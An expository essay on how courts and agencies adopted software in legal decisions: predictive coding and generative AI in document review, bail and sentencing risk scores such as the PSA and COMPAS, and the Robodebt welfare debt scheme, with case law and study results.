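Many lawyers regarded having people read every document as the standard that software had to meet. Grossman and Cormack collected evidence that it was a poor standard. One measure of agreement between reviewers is overlap, the number of documents both mark relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marks relevant. If one reviewer marks four documents and another marks three, with two in common, the overlap is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. In a test with professional search specialists, overlap between pairs ranged from 42% to 49%. In another, two teams of professional reviewers read the same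 5,000 documents from a government inquiry into the merger of Verizon and MCI, and their overlap was 28%.

Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot, who ran the Verizon test, also reported a more favorable figure, 70–75% agreement among reviewers. Both figures can be right because the agreement rate includes the many documents that both reviewers rejected, which are mostly easy to judge.

Reviewers' scores also depend on whose answers count as correct. When a senior lawyer at Verizon settled the disagreements, one team's recall was 77% and its precision 61%. When the researchers instead used the company's original production to the government as the standard, the same work had a recall of 49% and a precision of 20%.

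### Machine-assisted review against manual review

A fair comparison needs the same documents, requests and answer key for both methods. The Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs for search researchers, provided these. The track began in 2006 and gave teams a mock lawsuit and a large collection of real documents. In 2008 the collection held almost seven million documents from tobacco litigation. H5, a San Francisco company, achieved 62% recall and 81% precision on one request after examining 7,992 of them.

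In 2009 the organisers used 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and wrote seven document requests. One asked for anything about destroying or keeping documents and another for anything about fantasy football. To create the answer key, law students and employees of professional review firms labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. Teams could appeal against labels they thought wrong, and a senior lawyer known as the topic authority made the final decision.

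Grossman, a litigator, and Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, realised that the key could also be used to grade the reviewers. They compared five software-assisted reviews with the reviewers' original labels:

| Request | Software-assisted: recall / precision | Manual: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 78% / 91% | 76% / 5% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | 67% / 88% | 80% / 27% |
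| Financial forecasts | 87% / 69% | 25% / 13% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 76% / 84% | 37% / 26% |
| Fantasy football | 76% / 91% | 79% / 89% |
| Average | 77% / 85% | 59% / 32% |

The difference in average precision between software-assisted and manual review was very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, and the two methods had about the same recall on the football request. In the software-assisted reviews, people read an average of 1.9% of the collection. Cormack's team at Waterloo spent about 118 hours on four requests.

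Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that the manual reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They classed 65% as plain errors, 31% as misreadings of the guidelines, and only 4% as open to debate. One reviewer had rejected an email whose sender planned to be "shredding 'till 11am". Although they classified the documents themselves, rejecting that email is hard to defend.

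The comparison has a selection problem because it covers only two of the eleven teams, which were chosen as the most likely to beat manual review, and one was Cormack's own. H5 used large numbers of narrow queries instead of a learning classifier, so only the four Waterloo reviews were predictive coding in the strict sense. The results therefore show that the best software-assisted teams beat ordinary reviewers, but they are much weaker evidence of how an average product would perform at an average firm. Some other choices favoured manual review, since the reviewers had more detailed guidance than the teams and any of their mistakes that nobody appealed counted as correct. After the 2011 results came out, eDiscovery Daily, a software vendor's blog, quoted the organisers' conclusion that several teams had reached about the highest recall that current methods could measure.

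### Da Silva Moore v. Publicis

In October 2011 Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in Manhattan, published an article on predictive coding in a legal technology magazine. Magistrate judges manage much of the pretrial work in federal cases, including discovery. Peck noted that no reported decision had ruled on the technique, and that many lawyers seemed to be waiting for one. Until one came, he wrote, they would have to treat his article "as a sign of judicial approval". He issued such a decision four months later.

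Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL, alleging that the companies paid and promoted women less than men. MSL held about three million emails and wanted to use predictive coding to narrow them down. When its lawyers mentioned this at their first conference with Peck, he remarked that they must have thought they had "died and went to Heaven" when the case came to him. The women's lawyers objected to how MSL planned to use the technology, though not to the technology itself. Their main objection was that MSL would review and hand over only the 40,000 top-ranked emails, at a cost of $5 each. Peck rejected that limit because nobody could yet know what the lower-ranked emails contained.

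The protocol, which Peck approved on 17 February 2012 and described a week later in his opinion in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), had four stages:

1. MSL's senior lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 emails.
2. They added examples that they picked by judgement or found with keywords, and labelled about 4,000 more from keywords that the plaintiffs proposed.
3. In seven rounds, they would check at least 500 emails each time and correct the software, with more rounds if the ranking had not settled.
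4. They would read a random sample of 2,399 emails from those that the software had rejected.

The sample size of 2,399 comes from the standard formula for a sample accurate to within two percentage points 95% of the time. The calculation is 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401, which falls to 2,399 after a small correction for a collection of three million. The two-point margin applies to the share of all emails that are relevant, not to recall. If 1% of MSL's emails were relevant, the first sample would contain only about 24 of them. Finding 12 relevant emails in the final sample would be a rate of only 0.5%, but it would suggest that nearly 15,000 relevant emails were missed among the three million rejected.

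MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged email it used in training and checking, including the irrelevant ones. Peck wrote that this openness made approval easier.

The plaintiffs filed objections two days before Peck's written opinion. They argued that the procedural rules required MSL's lawyers to certify the results as complete, which the lawyers could not do. Peck replied that this duty applied to a different kind of disclosure, and that no lawyer with three million emails could honestly promise completeness under any method. The plaintiffs also argued that he should have tested the software under the rules for expert evidence. He answered that those rules govern what a jury may hear at trial, and that the court would decide whether to admit an email found by software in the same way as any other email.

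The plaintiffs' best objection was that MSL had not said how many missed emails would be too many. Peck thought it was too early to set a number, because a few missed emails that repeated known facts might not matter, while a single highly damaging one might require retraining the software. That was reasonable, but it left the plaintiffs agreeing to a test before anyone had defined what would count as failing it.

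Andrew Carter, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld Peck's rulings on 26 April 2012 (Dollarhide, 2012). That month the plaintiffs also asked Peck to step aside, arguing that he appeared biased because he had supported predictive coding in articles and at conferences, sometimes alongside one of MSL's lawyers. Peck refused in June. Carter let the refusal stand, and in 2013 the federal appeals court declined to intervene.

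In a footnote, Peck corrected the bloggers who had written that he ordered the parties to use predictive coding. The parties had agreed to use it, and he decided only how they would do so. This made the first judicial approval of predictive coding an easy case, as Peck acknowledged.

### Later rulings

On 23 April 2012, three days before Carter's ruling, a Virginia judge allowed the defendants in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* to use predictive coding over the other side's objection. The defendants had estimated that human reviewers would find 60% of the relevant documents, keyword searches 20%, and predictive coding at least 75%. Their opponents wanted all the relevant documents. The judge's short order left them free to complain later that the production was incomplete.

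Other judges had to decide how much control each side should have over the method. In October 2012 a Delaware judge ordered both sides to use predictive coding though neither had asked for it, and later let the plaintiffs opt out because they had too few documents to justify the cost. In 2013 Biomet, defending lawsuits over hip implants, used keywords to cut down 19.5 million documents before applying predictive coding. The plaintiffs wanted it to start again without the keywords, but the judge refused because the extra search might cost millions of dollars. He later found no rule that let him make Biomet reveal which documents it had used for training, though he urged the company to reconsider.

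In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* in March 2015, Peck wrote that it was now settled law that courts would let a party use TAR to review its own documents. He also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, because lawyers would avoid it if they expected to spend the savings arguing about its use.

*Hyles v. New York City* raised the opposite question in August 2016. The plaintiff, a former city employee alleging discrimination, wanted Peck to make the city use TAR instead of keywords. Peck, who had called this the tougher question in 2012, thought TAR would probably work better. But he held that the party producing the documents was best placed to choose the method, provided its choice was reasonable. He added that refusing to use TAR might become unreasonable in the future, but was not yet.

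Courts abroad followed the American cases. The Irish High Court approved TAR in *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* in 2015, in a judgment that cites Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study. In February 2016 an English judge, Master Matthews, approved predictive coding in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*, where about three million documents remained after duplicates were removed. Both sides had agreed to it, as in *Da Silva Moore*. The judge found nothing in the English rules that forbade it, and noted that full manual review would cost far more.

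### Why judges could say yes

None of these judges needed a new statute or rule, because discovery rules require a reasonable search at a proportionate cost and leave the method to the lawyers. Lawyers did not strictly need permission to use the software either, and Peck knew of some who were already using it in 2011. But lawyers wanted a judge's assurance that the court would not punish them for it.

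The task also belonged to one of the parties, since MSL's lawyers had always had to search MSL's files and remained answerable for the result whichever tool they chose. No judge handed over any part of the judicial function, whereas letting a program rule on the discrimination claim would have delegated a decision that the law reserves to a court.

Error rates also mattered, because Peck could cite measurements for manual review, keywords and software on similar tasks, and the protocol would produce another measurement in the case itself. He wrote in his 2011 article that he might care less about the science inside the "black box" than about whether it produced high recall and precision. A judge can take that view only when someone can check the output, as a senior lawyer can in document review, where it usually takes a few seconds to tell whether an email is relevant.

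The women's lawyers also had a reason to look for the system's mistakes. They could study the training examples, propose keywords and return to court if the results looked wrong. Mistakes were easy to correct, because MSL could retrain the program and hand over more emails before trial. I expect the same features to speed approval elsewhere.

### Slow uptake after quick approval

According to the International Legal Technology Association (ILTA), lawyers were slow to adopt TAR even after courts had approved it because they saw it as risky, validating the results took effort, and they were uncomfortable with statistics. In 2016, four years after *Da Silva Moore*, a law review article was still analysing the "slow adoption rate" of predictive coding.

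The early cases suggest further reasons. In a pair of wage disputes against hospital groups in western New York, the parties spent more than a year failing to agree on a keyword search of 200,000 to 300,000 emails. When the judge suggested predictive coding, they began a new dispute over the plaintiffs' consultant. A party that followed MSL's example had to show its opponent irrelevant internal emails, which few companies want to do. In a small case, the software could cost more than it saved, as the Delaware plaintiffs found. Firms that bill by the hour had the same reason for caution as with expert systems.

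Good figures on how often lawyers use TAR are scarce. Court opinions record only disputes, so they miss every case in which the parties agreed or nobody asked. Formal disclosures would also undercount use because, as Guruli notes, lawyers need not disclose TAR when they use it only to decide what to read first. The remaining evidence comes from people in the trade, some of whom sell the software. Moreman (2025), in *Gen AI and TAR*, calls TAR a preferred choice over the past decade and says that many review platforms include it in their standard price. The 2026 history in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy likewise describes it as routine in large reviews. TAR therefore became routine between 2016 and 2025, probably nearer the middle of that period than either end, and mainly in large cases.

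### Generative AI review

A large language model can review documents without labelled examples. Lawyers describe the case and the kinds of documents that matter, much as they would in a memo to junior reviewers. The model then gives each document a score, often with an explanation and a quotation from the text. Lawyers can still check the results by sampling them and calculating recall.

Robert Keeling and three colleagues at Redgrave, a law firm that specialises in electronic discovery, tested Relativity's aiR for Review software on 1,600 emails and attachments from a closed case in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. They first refined their instructions on batches of 50, and the run took about 35 minutes. Two lawyers who had led the original review then each reviewed half the sample to produce the answer key.

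The lawyers judged 559 documents relevant. The software marked 554 documents as relevant and was correct on 469, which gives 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, an excerpt by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues that circulated before publication, gave 89% recall and 85% precision, but the published figures replace these. The software also marked 368 documents as borderline. Counting those as relevant raises recall to 96.2% and cuts precision to 58.4%, so a legal team can choose between missing fewer relevant documents and reading fewer documents overall.

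The precision figure depends on the share of relevant documents, which was 35% in this sample. The software wrongly marked 85 of the 1,041 irrelevant documents (about 8%) as relevant. If it made errors at the same rates in a collection of 100,000 documents of which 5% were relevant, it would find about 4,200 relevant documents and wrongly mark about 7,800 others, for a precision of about 35%. Many real collections are closer to 5% relevant than to 35%.

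The software did worse when a document's text did not contain the answer. One category covered only documents from 2023, and because the software had no access to file dates, just 18% of the documents it put in that category belonged there. It also could not detect whether a box on a form had been ticked. The underlying model dated from May 2024, so newer models may avoid some of these errors, but they still cannot use a date that the software doesn't give them.

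Other tests support the same conclusion, but they come largely from people with an interest in the product. Omrani, Yang and colleagues, most of whom worked for Relativity or a related consultancy, reported 96% recall and 60% precision in *Beyond the Bar*. Keeling's *Results Are In*, a post on Relativity's site, describes a comparison with predictive coding on about 45,000 documents. According to Conventus Law's account of that test, the generative tool flagged more documents and had lower precision. Language models are therefore not clearly better than predictive coding at this task, though they spare lawyers the labelling.

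Courts have yet to approve generative review as Peck approved TAR. An article in the same 2026 journal issue noted that no precedent specifically addressed it. The article argues that lawyers can defend it without one, by measuring the results as they would for any other method. In its worked example, a million documents are split among three methods: people read 200,000, predictive coding handles 300,000 and a language model classifies 500,000. The lawyers then test the whole production with a single random sample of 1,600 documents. If 400 of those are relevant and the review caught 350, recall is 87.5%, give or take about three points. A sample of 1,600 is enough because a quarter of the collection is relevant. If only 1% were relevant, the lawyers would need to sample 40,000 documents to get 400 relevant ones.

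Lawyers seem to be adopting language models faster than they adopted TAR. In a 2025 survey of 657 in-house lawyers by the Association of Corporate Counsel, 52% already used generative AI at work, more than double the share a year earlier. That figure covers every kind of legal task, from drafting emails upwards, and doesn't show how many use it for discovery. Cyphert (2026), in *Making Technology Work for Lawyers*, draws lessons from the history of TAR for using generative AI well. Judging by that history, a favourable ruling may change little until lawyers also have a cheap, agreed way to check the results. Keeling and his colleagues expect a similar difficulty now, and warn that arguments over disclosure and validation could make generative review cost more than older methods.

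The milestones for the two technologies are:

| Milestone | Predictive coding | Generative AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Working system | 2009, in the TREC tests | By 2024 |
| Official permission | February 2012 in the US, 2015 in Ireland, February 2016 in England | No specific precedent by spring 2026 |
| Routine use | Between 2016 and 2025, in large cases | No reliable figures |
| Deciding role | Over which documents go unread, by 2013; over disputes, never | Over which documents go unread, in some reviews |

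The last row reflects the software's deciding role over low-ranked emails that lawyers leave unread. In a patent-related case against the chipmaker Qualcomm, software sorted almost 12 million records and lawyers read only the ones it selected. In February 2013 the judge found this reasonable and ordered the losing side to pay the $2.8 million bill.

### Finding documents and deciding cases

Judging relevance is a little like adjudication. The request is the rule, the email is the facts, and a reviewer decides whether the email falls under the request. Some emails are borderline cases, as some questions of ordinary residence were under the British Nationality Act. Even if the fantasy football request covers football in general, it is unclear whether it covers a message about leaving early for a stepson's game. A reviewer decided that it did not, and the topic authority later decided that it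 did.

A relevance decision matters far less to the people in the case than a judgment does. Wrongly rejecting an email usually does the other side little harm, because similar emails get through and a lawyer can ask for more. The party doing the search isn't neutral and doesn't have to give reasons for each choice. A judgment settles a dispute for good unless a higher court reverses it, and the loser has a right to know the reasons.

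Most legal disputes also have no equivalent of the topic authority. Grossman and Cormack could calculate recall because everyone accepted a senior lawyer's view as the correct answer. An appeal court plays that role only in cases that someone appeals, which are not a random sample. Researchers could have several judges decide the same file independently and treat the majority view as correct. The Verizon reviewers' 28% overlap suggests that researchers should first measure how often the judges agree.

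Large benefit programmes are more like document review. An agency that refuses 50,000 claims a year could draw 1,000 refusals at random, have experienced officials decide them again and publish the error rate, just as MSL agreed to sample the emails its software rejected. If the officials reversed 30, the agency could estimate that it had wrongly refused about 1,500 people. It would still have to find those people, however low the error rate, because each has a separate claim.

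## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

A risk score estimates, from a person's record, how likely that person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. American judges receive the scores shortly after an arrest, when they decide whether a defendant can go home until trial, and again at sentencing. Unlike predictive coding, which helped one party prepare its case, a risk score bears directly on the question the judge has to decide. Legislatures and courts approved the scores anyway, but many judges went on deciding much as they had before.

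### From a record to a recommendation

After an arrest, a judge can release the defendant on a promise to return (release on recognizance, or a signature bond) or demand cash bail, a deposit that the defendant forfeits by failing to appear. Someone who cannot pay usually stays in jail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is meant to inform this choice. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded the PSA, and researchers developed it using about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. Its nine factors cover age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender.

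Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old woman for shoplifting. She has another charge pending and one old conviction, and she missed a court date last year. The formula in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives her these points for failure to appear:

- pending charge: 1
- prior conviction: 1
- one missed court date in the past two years: 2 (two or more would count 4)
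- missed court date before that: 0 (any would count 1)

A defendant who missed one hearing last year has 4 of 7 possible points for failure to appear. A conversion table in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) turns 3 or 4 points into a score of 4 on a six-point scale. A second missed hearing last year would have given her 6 points and a score of 5. The score for new arrests works the same way, with up to 13 points, two of them for being under 23. A third calculation produces only a yes-or-no flag for violence. Anyone could do these sums on paper, but the same organization's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, to avoid human error. It also requires each report to show the person's result on all nine factors.

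A local table then turns the scores into a recommendation. In an example on Fresno County's website, a failure-to-appear score of 1 and a new-arrest score of 2 lead to release on recognizance, while scores of 5 and 6 lead to release with pretrial services. Local officials choose the cut-offs according to how much risk they will accept and how much supervision they can afford, so the recommendation reflects local policy as well as predicted risk. The economist Alex Albright separated the effect of the recommendations from that of the predictions by studying Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when the recommendations changed but the predictions did not. Albright found that the recommendations themselves affected judges' decisions.

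### State v. Loomis

COMPAS, a commercial tool, is much less open. It draws on 137 questions, according to eDiscovery Daily, on topics including criminal history, work, education, social life and beliefs. Its vendor treats the weights as a trade secret.

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the score when ruling out probation and sentencing him to six years in prison.

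Loomis appealed, arguing that the formula's secrecy prevented him from challenging the score's scientific validity and that COMPAS wrongly took gender into account. According to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the state replied that he had seen his scores and answers and could point out mistakes. This reply was incomplete, because Loomis could show that his answers were recorded wrongly but not that the formula gave one of them too much weight.

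On 13 July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. It accepted that including gender made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women. But a judge may not use COMPAS to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court required presentence reports that include a COMPAS score to carry written warnings:

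- The vendor does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies raise the question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change.
- Its developers built it for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

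These warnings give judges reasons to doubt a risk score but don't indicate how far to discount it. Judges can also easily meet the demand for independent reasons, because every file contains an offence and usually a criminal record. A judge who relied almost entirely on the score could therefore write the same explanation as one who ignored it.

### Why the scores escaped the tests used at trial

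At trial, a party that offers scientific evidence may have to show that the method behind it is reliable. Judge Peck had refused to apply that test to predictive coding because the test governs what a jury may hear. The test did not apply to risk scores either, because Federal Rule of Evidence 1101 exempts bail and sentencing hearings from nearly all the rules of evidence, and Wisconsin has a similar exemption.

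The exemption predates the software. In 1949 the US Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider information beyond the trial evidence, reasoning that a punishment should fit the offender as well as the crime. Bail decisions also come too soon after arrest for opposing experts to testify. In the Utah counties studied in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), judges make the first decision from a paper file, without hearing from either side.

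Loomis therefore had to rely on the constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he had to show that something was inaccurate. Nobody had to prove that COMPAS worked on Wisconsin defendants before a judge used it. Pretrial scores came into use just as informally. Dane and Milwaukee counties were already using them when a legislative committee backed a bill in January 2018 to make clear that Wisconsin judges could consider them at bail hearings, PBS Wisconsin reported.

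### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky had used some form of pretrial score since the 1970s, though not consistently. In 2011 a new law made the assessment mandatory and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could decide otherwise.

Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, compared cases before and after the change. The share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept's (2020) report on her study. In a later brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released on any terms rose from 63% to 67%. Full compliance would have raised it by 37 points, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. Overall release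 probably rose less than release without bail because some defendants released without bail would otherwise have paid it. The median judge waived money bail for only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, though some judges waived it for more than 70% and others almost never did.

Virginia piloted its sentencing score in the late 1990s and adopted it statewide in 2002. Legislators had lengthened sentences for violent crime and wanted to free up prison space by sending the lowest-risk 25% of drug, fraud and larceny offenders to probation or other lighter punishments. Stevenson and Doleac found that the diversion rate went from 34% to 33%, and the share of eligible offenders sent to jail or prison went from 81% to 82%. Judges rejected 57% of the recommendations for diversion and 27% of those against it, according to their figures in *Risk Assessment as Policy*.

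*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) concluded that judges changed their sentencing in response to risk scores, but departed from the tool's advice in systematic ways. For example, they were lenient towards young offenders, whom the tool rated as high risk because young people reoffend more. The study detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In its simulations, following the tool's advice strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences, which many judges would consider a mistake.

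A newer study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, seems to contradict this. It reports markedly less jail time for people with low scores and continuing bias against Black offenders. Both studies could be right, since the statewide average could stay about the same if judges treated low scorers more gently and high scorers more harshly.

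### The Dane County trial

Comparing the years before and after a reform can mix its effects with those of other changes, such as a new prosecutor or a fall in crime. Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem with a randomized trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Clerks calculated the PSA in every eligible case but gave it to the court commissioner, the official who sets bail there, only if the case number ended in an even digit.

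Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year and found little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' behaviour. Using a slightly updated version of the same data, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, counted how often the decision matched the recommendation:

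| | Commissioner did not see the PSA | Commissioner saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA favoured cash bail, commissioner did not | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Commissioner required cash bail, PSA did not | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Commissioners who saw the PSA's recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, compared with 70% for those who had not seen it, so the PSA accounts for only about five or six points of the agreement. It also barely changed the share of cases given cash bail, which was about 25% in both groups. Following every recommendation would have raised that share to about 36%.

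*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial, with two years of follow-up. Bail decisions shifted moderately towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, the share given signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA group were accused of a new offence before their cases ended, against 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

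Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. Cash bail may also have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could have improved the outcome in only about one case in twenty.

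The county planned to start printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, four years before the final report (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the commissioners did. So would Llama 3, a language model that received only a dozen facts about each defendant. A defendant who stays in jail has no chance to skip court, so researchers can't see whether detaining that person was necessary. The study therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for these cases, and its findings held despite the uncertainty. Llama 3 is now well behind the best models, and it had neither the police affidavit nor the lawyers' arguments, so its result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with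 the full file.

### Why judges depart from the advice

Judges in the Utah trial departed from recommendations far more often. Imai, Shin and colleagues report on 9,855 first arrests there. When the PSA recommended release, judges required cash bail about 80% of the time if they had not seen the PSA and about 72% of the time if they had. According to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that local judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations in as many as 66% of cases.

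Some departures rest on facts that the score leaves out, such as what the police officer saw or whether the defendant has a job. Stevenson and Doleac also point to elections. Voters may punish a judge who frees someone who then commits a crime, but they rarely notice a harmless person in jail. In New Jersey, where governors who favoured bail reform appointed the judges, the jail population fell sharply after a reform that included a risk score. But the reform also cut back money bail, so the drop cannot be attributed to the score alone.

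People with less independence than judges seem to follow scores more closely. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement almost never overrode their tool when it recommended detention, and suggests that they may have lacked the independence to do so. An agency can discipline staff who refuse to follow software, whereas a court administrator has little power over a judge.

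### The dispute over racial bias

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 24% of white defendants. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both claims were largely correct because they relied on different measures of fairness.

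Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A score flags 500 people in the first group, 300 of them correctly, and 200 in the second, 120 of them correctly. Its precision and recall are both 60% in each group. But it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who would not reoffend (40%), and only 80 of the 800 in the second (10%). When the underlying rates differ, no imperfect score can equalise all these measures, so somebody has to choose which matters most.

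The rates themselves are also disputed. Most of these tools predict arrests, and if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will look riskier than people who behave the same way elsewhere. Defenders answer that judges rely on the same arrest records, and that a published formula can at least be inspected. The inspection argument supports the PSA, whose formula is public, but is weak for COMPAS, whose formula is proprietary.

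### California's referendum and current use

In August 2018 California's governor signed SB 10, a law to replace money bail with a system that relied partly on risk scores. The bail industry, which stood to lose its business, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. Some civil rights groups also opposed the law because they expected the scores to reproduce racial disparities. In November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law, and it never took effect. It is unclear how much the vote reflected opposition to algorithms, since a "no" also kept money bail. Earlier that year the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted pretrial risk scores, withdrew its support for them.

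Many places kept their tools. Stevenson and Doleac counted at least six whole states using scores at the pretrial stage in 2018, and at least 28 using them at sentencing. In June 2026 Imai, Shin and colleagues wrote that dozens of jurisdictions give judges the PSA. New York City has its own tool, and *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examines how far the city's judges follow it. The scores remain advisory in most places, and judges frequently ignore them (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*).

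### Official permission and real influence

| Tool | Working system | Official permission | Routine use | Deciding role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky's pretrial scores | 1970s | Mandatory from 2011 | From 2011 | Release on some minor charges, phased in 2013–2017 |
| Virginia's sentencing score | Late 1990s, as a pilot | 2002, statewide | From 2002 | None |
| COMPAS at sentencing in Wisconsin | 1998 | July 2016, with limits | By 2016 | The 2016 ruling rules it out |
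| PSA in Dane County | 2013, in Kentucky | 2017, for the trial | January 2020 | None |

Officials could make risk scores routine quickly by ordering staff to put one in every file. That is a weaker kind of routine use than a lawyer's choice to use predictive coding, because the judge may not look at the score. A count of the jurisdictions using risk scores in 2018 would have shown rapid adoption, even though Virginia's diversion rate had hardly changed in over a decade. The best measure of influence compares decisions made with and without the software's advice, as was done in Dane County, but few courts collect that data.

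Kentucky went furthest towards letting risk scores decide. Judges there made a bail decision for everyone arrested until the state introduced its Administrative Release program. The program automatically released defendants with low enough scores and minor, nonviolent charges, and judges decided the remaining cases (Albright 2025). It could only release people, so keeping someone in jail still required a judge.

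## Liability: automated benefit decisions and a ruling said to be written by AI

Kentucky's release program could only help the people whose cases it decided, but two government agencies let software make findings against people. Australia's welfare agency did so in the debt program known as Robodebt, and Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency did so with a system named MiDAS. Both wrongly accused large numbers of claimants, and both governments later paid compensation. Fear of being sued stopped neither agency, though it is commonly thought to slow the automation of legal decisions. Judges have even less to fear, since a US federal court ruled in August 2026 that a judge accused of leaving a whole decision to AI was immune from suit.

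### How Robodebt created debts

Australian unemployment benefit depends on a claimant's income in each fortnight. The welfare office, Centrelink, had the fortnightly figures that claimants reported, while the tax office had totals for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt compared the two by spreading the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, at A$2,000 each. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. To keep the sums simple, say that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 (the real rates were more complicated):

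- correct benefit at no income = A$600
- benefit at an assumed income of A$1,000 = 600 − 0.5 × 900 = A$150
- supposed overpayment = 13 × (600 − 150) = A$5,850

She owes none of this. But a man who earned A$2,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits, hid it, and had no income for the rest of the year would have the same annual total as hers, so the total can't show who was honest. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Justice Bernard Murphy pointed out in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

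When the figures differed, Centrelink told the claimant to explain why. If she did not send enough information, the agency treated the calculated amount as a debt and could take it from her later benefits, tax refunds or bank account. The system therefore had a deciding role, and it was up to the claimant to intervene. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the system in effect made recipients prove that they owed nothing. Officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually by agreement.

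The program ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. During that time the federal government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judgment also quotes a Royal Commission's account of how the program won approval. In late 2014 lawyers in the social services department warned that the law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation, and Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop it on that basis. But by 3 March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. The government expected the wider package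 to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this program.

Robodebt has no error rate of the kind a sample review would produce. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for any debt calculated by averaging alone, and in 2020 decided to cut all the averaged debts to zero. Some of those 433,000 people may have owed something, but averaging could not establish how much.

### Eleven years of Robodebt litigation and compensation

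By the end of 2016 the program faced heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The tribunal that reviewed agency decisions also rejected averaging in numerous cases. But each ruling settled only one claimant's debt, and the government continued the program for almost three more years. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case brought by claimant Deanna Amato and stopped raising debts from averages alone. A class action began the same month.

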